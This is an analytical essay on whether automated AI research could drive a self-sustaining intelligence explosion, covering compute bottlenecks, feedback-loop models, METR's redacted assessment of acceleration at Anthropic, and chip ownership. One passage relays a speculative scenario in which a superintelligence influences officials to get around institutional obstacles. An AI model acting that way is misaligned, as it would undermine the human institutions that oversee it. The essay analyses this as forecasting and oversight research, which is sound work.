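A better model does not remove most of what slows the later stages. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop, in which better driving allowed more driving, which produced more data. But this took more than two decades because developers could expand the driving only as far as safety allowed. The essay also describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

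Adaptation is the least predictable stage because people often cannot do it alone. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses may need its insurer, its regulator and its doctors' professional body to change their rules at about the same time. This coordination does not require a national plan for AI.

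The economic historian Paul David found a similar delay in the electrification of American factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. The economist Paul Krugman thinks this is a good example, but gives equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. According to a historical essay from the IMF (2025), railways and computers once raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as today's.

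None of these technologies could take over the research that improved it, so their history is better evidence about how AI will spread than about how fast laboratories will develop it.

### Weak links and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones has a more general argument for expecting delay, which he calls the problem of weak links. Many tasks depend on one another, so the ones that people do worst or slowest strongly limit output. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to design the molecule and eight to test it and get approval. An AI that designs the molecule instantly saves two years, and an even better one saves no more. The size of the effect depends on how far an abundant input can replace a scarce one. If AI later speeds up the trials, the delay shrinks, so the argument gives a reason to expect slow change but doesn't set a limit on how fast change can be.

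In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it:

- Good ideas become harder to find.
- One slow part can hold up a whole process.
- Hardware runs into physical limits.
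- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess programs.

The estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they fall on both sides of the threshold. The argument from steady gains depends on the scale used to measure ability. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows which kind of scale suits research ability. Thorstad's objections are also mainly about speed. An AI that improved steadily for thirty years could still outperform large organisations, but institutions would have had much longer to influence how it did so.

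### Evidence from firms and programmers

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, about 18 per cent reported using AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. The Bureau asked the same question both times, so a change of wording cannot explain the rise. If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. But the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a company where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI.

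Narayanan and Kapoor think that the amount of use matters more than the number of users. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They add that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Both figures are old for a fast-moving technology. The second rose sharply when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so the obstacle had been the product's design rather than users' habits.

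Measures of AI use can vary widely with the question asked. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they used AI to help with diagnosis, up one percentage point from 2023. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Many of them seem to have started without waiting for their hospitals to buy AI tools.

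Software is a good place to look for weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of their work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases, the finished versions that users get, by only 30 per cent. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved the releases, but downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

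Part of the reason may be that people still have to check the code. He et al. (2026), who studied 802 developers, point to the limits of human review. If AI triples the code a team writes but reviewers can read only as much as before, two thirds of it has to wait or be released unread.

A frontier laboratory may have the same problem. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Its models' rate of improvement rose far less, by a factor of 1.9 according to METR. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, but a gap this large suggests that writing code was not the main constraint on the research.

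### Adopting, checking and permitting

Institutions need different abilities to use AI, check its work, and approve the construction it depends on. A shortage of one ability would affect superintelligence differently from a shortage of another.

AI's effects depend mostly on society's ability to adopt it. If a country's hospitals and courts ignored AI, its people would miss many of the benefits, but its laboratories could keep building better models. Slow adoption does less to prevent harm because, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026, an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. Society could therefore face some of the dangers well before it gets most of the benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen defences throughout society, and they are wary of emergency restrictions on what AI companies may release.

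A hospital has to check that an AI's diagnoses are reliable before acting on them, and a laboratory has to check that an AI's experiments are sound before building on them. Outsiders often lack the material they need to check an AI's work. In May 2026 Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noticed that this prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied an existing system.

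A laboratory in a hurry can skip checks or leave them to another AI. A lack of human reviewers would therefore slow a careful company, but a careless one might work just as fast and make more mistakes. The ability to check research matters most for reaching superintelligence safely. It would also limit how soon anyone could reach superintelligence if unchecked errors spoiled enough of the research.

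Of the things institutions control, building permits most directly affect progress toward superintelligence. Local pauses on data-centre approvals, for example, can delay a laboratory that has the money for more compute. Slow permits would matter much less if better software on existing chips were enough to reach superintelligence.

### When the laboratory is its own first customer

AI Futures Project mainly replies that AI research does not have to wait for most of the economy to adopt AI. Its writers think that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious users such as hospitals, when the boldest users will set the pace. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are the laboratories themselves, the government and the military. A laboratory faces little regulation, knows its models better than anyone else, and can put a new one to work immediately. When a tool helps with AI research, its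 first users may work in the same office as the people who invented it.

Recent events support this reply, since Anthropic's models began to improve faster while only about a fifth of American firms used AI at all.

AI Futures Project goes further, suggesting that a laboratory with a superintelligence could use it to get around the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. This is much more speculative. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises a genre of writing in which AGI simply dissolves human institutions. A superintelligence could write an excellent application for a power station, but if the law requires a public hearing, someone still has to hold the hearing or change the law.

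Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement will not produce superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. This argument is more convincing about using AI than about developing it, because outside obstacles can stop a laboratory's development only if the laboratory still needs something from outside. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

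A laboratory still needs money. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the models further. They think this is already happening at individual companies and could speed up AI even without much effect on the wider economy. The loop makes progress at the frontier depend on customers, though not necessarily many.

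Suppose a laboratory triples its spending every year, funds it entirely from sales to American firms, and keeps a constant share of the firms that use AI. After three years it needs 27 times as much revenue. If adoption keeps rising at the Census rate, the proportion of firms using AI will grow from 22 to 40 per cent in that time, so the average customer would have to pay about 15 times as much. That is possible if AI takes over expensive work, and AI Futures Project notes that users' spending on AI has grown unusually fast. But it is unlikely if most firms keep using AI for only a few minutes a day. Investors could cover the difference for some time, but they too would be counting on future customers. The laboratory could avoid depending on customers only if the takeoff were short enough to fund from savings.

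Customers also use chips that could be doing research. Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of *AI 2027* published on Interconnects, notes that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 AI chips to train Llama 3. Lambert argues that if a little more research compute led to extremely rapid progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority. He therefore expects research's share of compute to fall, and would take that as a sign that no intelligence explosion is coming. But a falling share would be weak evidence on its own, because a company might serve customers now to pay for a larger research effort later.

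Customers may also supply knowledge that a laboratory cannot produce alone. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a basic difference between the two camps on this point. Superintelligence in *AI 2027* comes out of a fairly isolated laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect research and everyday use to keep correcting each other. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. They show how the narrow abilities could improve faster and faster in an isolated laboratory while the broad ones lagged behind for lack of data. An AI that excelled at improving its own training but could not run a clinical trial or settle a business dispute would fall short of superintelligence.

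AI Futures Project expects future systems to need far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from. If AI systems learn from experience as efficiently as people do, a laboratory's systems might gain broad abilities by working with a few willing partners. Otherwise, the laboratory will have to wait for hospitals, courts and factories to let AI do enough real work to learn from.

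## Can one laboratory's research loop sustain itself?

A laboratory may have to wait for computing time before it has to wait for hospitals and courts. AI research consists largely of experiments, and artificial researchers need computing time to run them. If clever researchers can compensate for a shortage of chips, one laboratory could make much of the progress towards superintelligence on the hardware it already has. If they can't, it will depend on chip makers, investors and power companies for as long as the work lasts.

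People disagree about whether a fixed stock of chips caps the pace of research and whether the feedback already under way is strong enough to keep speeding itself up.

### Unlimited researchers, limited chips

Suppose a laboratory gained a million excellent researchers but no additional chips. It would have more ideas, write better code and read the results more carefully. But if every promising idea still needed a test run on the same machines, most ideas would wait in a queue. The queue would also matter more over time, because good ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more tests.

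Economists describe this kind of shortage with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (human or artificial) and E is compute for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight of labour, a, is between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are perfect substitutes at ρ = 1 and complements when ρ is below 0, in which case no amount of one can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

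This is because, when ρ is −1, L^ρ is 1/L, which shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit. If E stays at 1, the formula then reduces to (1−a)^(1/ρ), which is 2 when a = 0.5. Infinitely many researchers, however able, would therefore only double the pace. When ρ is −0.2, they would multiply it by 32. The table shows the pace with a = 0.5 and no additional compute.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
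|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Tom Davidson works through the formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to Epoch AI. Epoch AI had taken a ρ of about −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would stop before it made algorithms ten times as efficient. Davidson writes that estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

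A ceiling on Y eventually slows progress even if r, the measure of whether automated research speeds itself up, is above 1. Once Y gets close to the ceiling, research effort stops growing, but improvements keep getting harder to find.

### Whether the ceiling is real

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. In most of the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also mostly capture changes within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and the data fit a ρ close to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. That may be possible, but they would have to find out which new way of working was better, which could also take experiments.

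He also objects that the estimates count additional workers but not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. The formula has no separate term for talent. If ability only adds to L, it runs into the same ceiling. It helps more if it lets researchers learn more from the same compute. For example, a researcher who can tell in advance which one of ten experiments is worth running learns as much from that one as others do from all ten.

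Davidson notes that, in the extreme case, enough researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. But AI researchers run on chips, so doing this would use up the computing power it was meant to save.

His best reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. E then rises as the software improves, and the ceiling rises with it. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that a laboratory with fixed chips can't run more of those. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

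Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both ways of counting in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed with relative prices. If compute gets cheaper and a company spends a larger share of its budget on it, the company is treating compute and researchers as substitutes.

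When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. This is the percentage change in the mix of researchers and compute for a one per cent change in their relative prices, and it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling. When they instead counted how many frontier-size experiments the compute could run, the elasticity was close to zero, meaning that researchers without such experiments would achieve almost nothing. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

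An elasticity of zero is hard to believe if taken literally, because it would mean that progress in algorithms slowed as frontier-sized experiments became scarcer, and nobody has shown that it did. Sceptics can reply that some of the measured efficiency gains may come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, as Epoch AI suspects. Data from four companies over at most eleven years are too limited to show which reading is right.

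Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would hardly slow a software explosion at first but could stop it later. He reasons partly from talks with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, which made a ceiling below ten seem implausible to him. That is weak evidence, since researchers can misjudge even the help they already have. An earlier report he co-wrote set ρ at 0, which he now considers a bit too high. Davidson is a leading defender of the idea of a software explosion, but he tentatively estimates only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that a laboratory could raise its effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

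### Running out of examples

The formula leaves out data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would be training models on roughly all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Adding researchers would help only if they found ways for models to learn more from the same text or ways to produce new examples.

Cunningham and colleagues cite several studies that expect a shortage of good data to hold AI back, and one, by Ho and colleagues, that does not. Ho and colleagues argue that most progress in algorithms has had the same effect as adding data, because better algorithms learn the same things from less data. If so, a research loop that improves algorithms also reduces its own need for data.

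Davidson mentions a "data flywheel" as another route. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and developers train the next model on the successful attempts. A computer can check an answer in mathematics or software in seconds, but checking a business strategy or a cancer treatment is slow or impossible. A flywheel could therefore make models excellent at much of AI research but leave them mediocre elsewhere, which is the gap between narrow and broad abilities that Cunningham and colleagues warn about. It also takes a lot of inference compute, so a laboratory that makes its own data partly replaces a shortage of text with a shortage of chips.

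### Two loops that must add up to more than one

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In their notation, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the capability of the resulting models.

Better algorithms affect the search for more of them in two ways. In what the paper calls the self-feedback loop, they change how hard the next improvement is, either by giving researchers something to build on or by using up an easy discovery. In the core feedback loop, they produce a more capable model, which then helps with the research. The core loop has two steps, and its strength is the product of their elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if the two loops together exceed one:

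(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.5. Suppose also that one per cent better algorithms raise capability by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more capability raises the pace of research by 0.8 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the two loops total 0.9. Even with this much help from AI, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7 per cent. If the models become more useful, so that 0.8 rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent.

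If AI did all the research, this condition would be the same as the earlier one that r must exceed 1. But it also applies while people still do part of the research, and it doesn't require a single moment of full automation, because it depends on how strongly each step responds.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how a shortage of people, experimental compute, inference compute or data could weaken the core loop after a promising start. A loop can therefore pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it.

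They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own output that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

The gap between 9 and 15 per cent a point is larger than it looks, because the percentages compound. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, estimates that Anthropic's models had been gaining roughly 15 points a year. A gain of that size makes research about 3.6 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, and about eight times as productive at 15 per cent.

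Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the return per point has been rising. Their figure also depends on engineers' own reports. If engineers exaggerate, the true return is below 9 per cent, and the loop is further from the threshold than it seems.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

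METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR did not rule out figures beyond these two, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) presents them as a range within which the answer could lie.

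The statistical estimate behind this judgement is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR got it by comparing how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The interval covers only part of the uncertainty:

- Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores give anything from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.
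- When METR includes the models of all developers, the figure is 1.4. It offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

The choice of dates can also matter. Forecasting AI Futures estimated the change in pace from public scores earlier in the year, partly by reading them off a graph. It got a 1.86-fold speed-up if the faster period began with the model Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6 a few months later. So few models fall in the faster period that one unusually good model can change the slope a lot.

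Unlike outsiders, METR could include three models that Anthropic finished between July and October but had not released. Infobae notes that this is why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's figure of about 80 per cent is only a guess about the current acceleration, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. A change in training methods could be one. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. That kind of acceleration can be explained without AI doing the research.

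METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This finding is the most relevant to the dispute about ceilings, but it is also one of the least secure, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and is not confident in its conclusion. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

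### Evidence the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the assessment, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The omissions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which are needed to calculate the strength of the two loops.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but without the details readers have to trust METR.

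There are some grounds for that trust. METR disclosed that a member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future for criticising the redactions.

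METR's access mattered because Anthropic's public account had been too cautious about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

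In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small, loosely worded survey of its staff.

### What a doubling could mean

An acceleration may not sustain itself. Anthropic's chips and staff were growing during the year that METR studied, but the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model holds both constant. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it is still unclear whether the models would have kept improving at this pace if compute had stopped growing.

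The doubling could also be a single step, with no further rise in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. They are evidence against it, but they cover only a few months.

Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold gain in productivity, twice what they reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The formula for combining labour and compute gives two ways to reconcile their estimate with METR's much smaller figure. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, it alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

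| | Staff are right | Staff exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 12 times | 3 times |
| ρ | −1.2 | 0 |
| Pace of progress, with a = 0.5 and constant compute | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Ceiling with unlimited labour | 1.8 times | None |

If the staff's 12-fold figure is right, a gain of only 1.9-fold means that compute is such a tight constraint that the laboratory has almost reached its ceiling, and better artificial researchers will add little. If the staff exaggerate fourfold, the same gain is consistent with a laboratory that has no apparent ceiling. An accurate 12-fold figure would therefore be evidence against an imminent explosion, although people sometimes cite it as proof of one. METR did not find a bottleneck, which favours the view that staff exaggerate.

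Programmers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can be wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much, because lower pay had changed who took part and some participants were running several agents at once.

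Another estimate uses code output instead of self-reports. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers produce. Research output would rise by less, since coding is only part of research. But he calculates that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about quality is doubtful because AI can write long-winded code. A doubling or tripling would fit the right-hand column of the table better than the left.

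The staff's estimate of their own productivity doubled in three or four months, which allows a rough check on the 15 per cent threshold. If Anthropic's index has about the same scale as Epoch AI's and was rising by 30 points a year, it would have risen by 7.5 to 10 points in that time. Productivity would then have grown by about 7 to 10 per cent a point, close to the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues found and still short of 15. This check relies on the same kind of self-report, so it can't confirm their figure, but it does show that a claimed twelvefold gain is compatible with a loop below the threshold.

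### The laboratories' own counts and the sceptics

The laboratories publish other measures of how far they have automated their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings were accurate, the share of work Claude leads does not measure how much faster research has become. If everything Claude led took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The share is more useful as a warning of where automation is heading than as a measure of the research loop, because the maximum speed-up rises steeply as the share approaches 100 per cent.

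OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Outsiders who have tested AI on less well-defined research have been less impressed. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A later run of one of the questions with an OpenAI model had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and laboratories have built better models since. Still, the failure suggests that the loop is weak at judging which results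 matter. Without that judgment, an agent that can carry out any experiment mostly adds more experiments to the queue for compute.

Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) makes a broader case against acceleration. Naam argues that OpenAI's models have hardly improved at real research tasks from the company's own work, even as their benchmark scores rose. METR's assessment, published two months later, weakens his case for doubting that progress has sped up, because it includes models he could not have known about. It does less to counter his claim about research tasks, since METR measured well-specified problems and is uncertain how far its result extends to messier ones.

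Like the sceptics, some people who study AI progress closely have misjudged its pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their underestimates are a reason to be cautious about any confident forecast of a stall.

On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. A breakdown by stage of research, with some indication of how much compute each gain needed, would be far more useful than another overall speed-up figure, which would add little. But that breakdown would contain the information that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

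### Experiments that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that laboratories could publish without revealing their methods. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research budgets divide among people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would narrow the estimates. It is still hard to tell from ordinary records what caused what, because everything at a laboratory grows at once, but experiments could separate the causes.

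A laboratory could give some research teams a hundred times as many agents as others but the same budget for experiments. The agents would need separate chips so that running them did not reduce that budget. With a at 0.5, the formula predicts that the better-staffed teams would progress twice as fast as the others if ρ is −1, six times as fast if it is −0.2 and ten times as fast if it is 0. These predictions differ enough to be distinguished even in noisy results. A tenfold increase in agents would be much less informative, because the predictions would range only from 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast.

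The dispute about frontier-sized experiments needs a different test. Agents would develop improvements to training using only small runs, and the laboratory would then try the best ones in a large run. If the gains carried over, Davidson would be right that researchers can learn most of what they need on little compute. If the gains mostly vanished, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version would look more plausible. The test would be expensive, but laboratories already run it informally whenever they choose methods for their next model.

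A company could measure the core loop directly by randomly assigning last year's model to some projects and its best model to the others. The difference in results would show how much a more capable model speeds up research, without relying on researchers' own sense of their productivity. Researchers would resist using the weaker model and might save their best ideas for projects with the stronger one. METR had related problems in its follow-up trial with programmers, where changes in who took part undermined the comparison.

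None of these experiments would show what happens over a year without new chips, because no leading laboratory would volunteer to go without them. A delayed power line or an interrupted supply of processors might force one to. If that laboratory's models kept improving faster and faster while its compute stayed fixed, it would be hard to argue that chips were the limiting factor.

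## Who controls the compute, and can dispersed groups do without it?

Every leading laboratory is still getting more chips, and none has had to work with a fixed stock. How far one could go alone therefore depends on who makes the chips, who owns them and who can cut off the supply. The companies and governments that control the chips would matter less if outsiders could pool small amounts of compute or manage with very little.

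### Few makers and few owners

At several stages of the chip supply chain, buyers have almost no choice. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines is the clearest case. TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Three companies make most of the chips' high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

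A few companies also own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter.

One company often owns the chips that another uses. The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five frontier laboratories. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

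| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Where it gets them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rents nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rents nearly all |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Parent company, which also rents chips to rivals |

Together they used about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. A merger of all five would have given OpenAI's researchers about three and a half times the compute they already had. But OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the two previous years, so another year of growth at that rate would have given them slightly more compute than the merger.

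The split between countries is just as uneven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries.

The largest single AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second, with about 946 megawatts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power, but Horinger has only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity because Huawei's chips do less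 computing per watt.

### Money, electricity and permission

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, mostly in chips and data centres, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). This is more than their current business can pay for. With Oracle included, the five companies' investment in the latest quarter exceeded their cash from operations by $31.8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in investment within six months. The bank's analysts think spending could still reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The construction boom therefore depends on lenders and shareholders staying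 confident, though they do not have to agree on a plan.

Even a company with enough money may have to wait for compute. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity.

Electricity can be harder to get than money. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects' finances, ownership, and use of power and water. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. Texas's record demand is 91 gigawatts (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). OpenAI's fleet had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so very little of this requested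 power can be for frontier AI, and developers will probably never build much of what they have requested.

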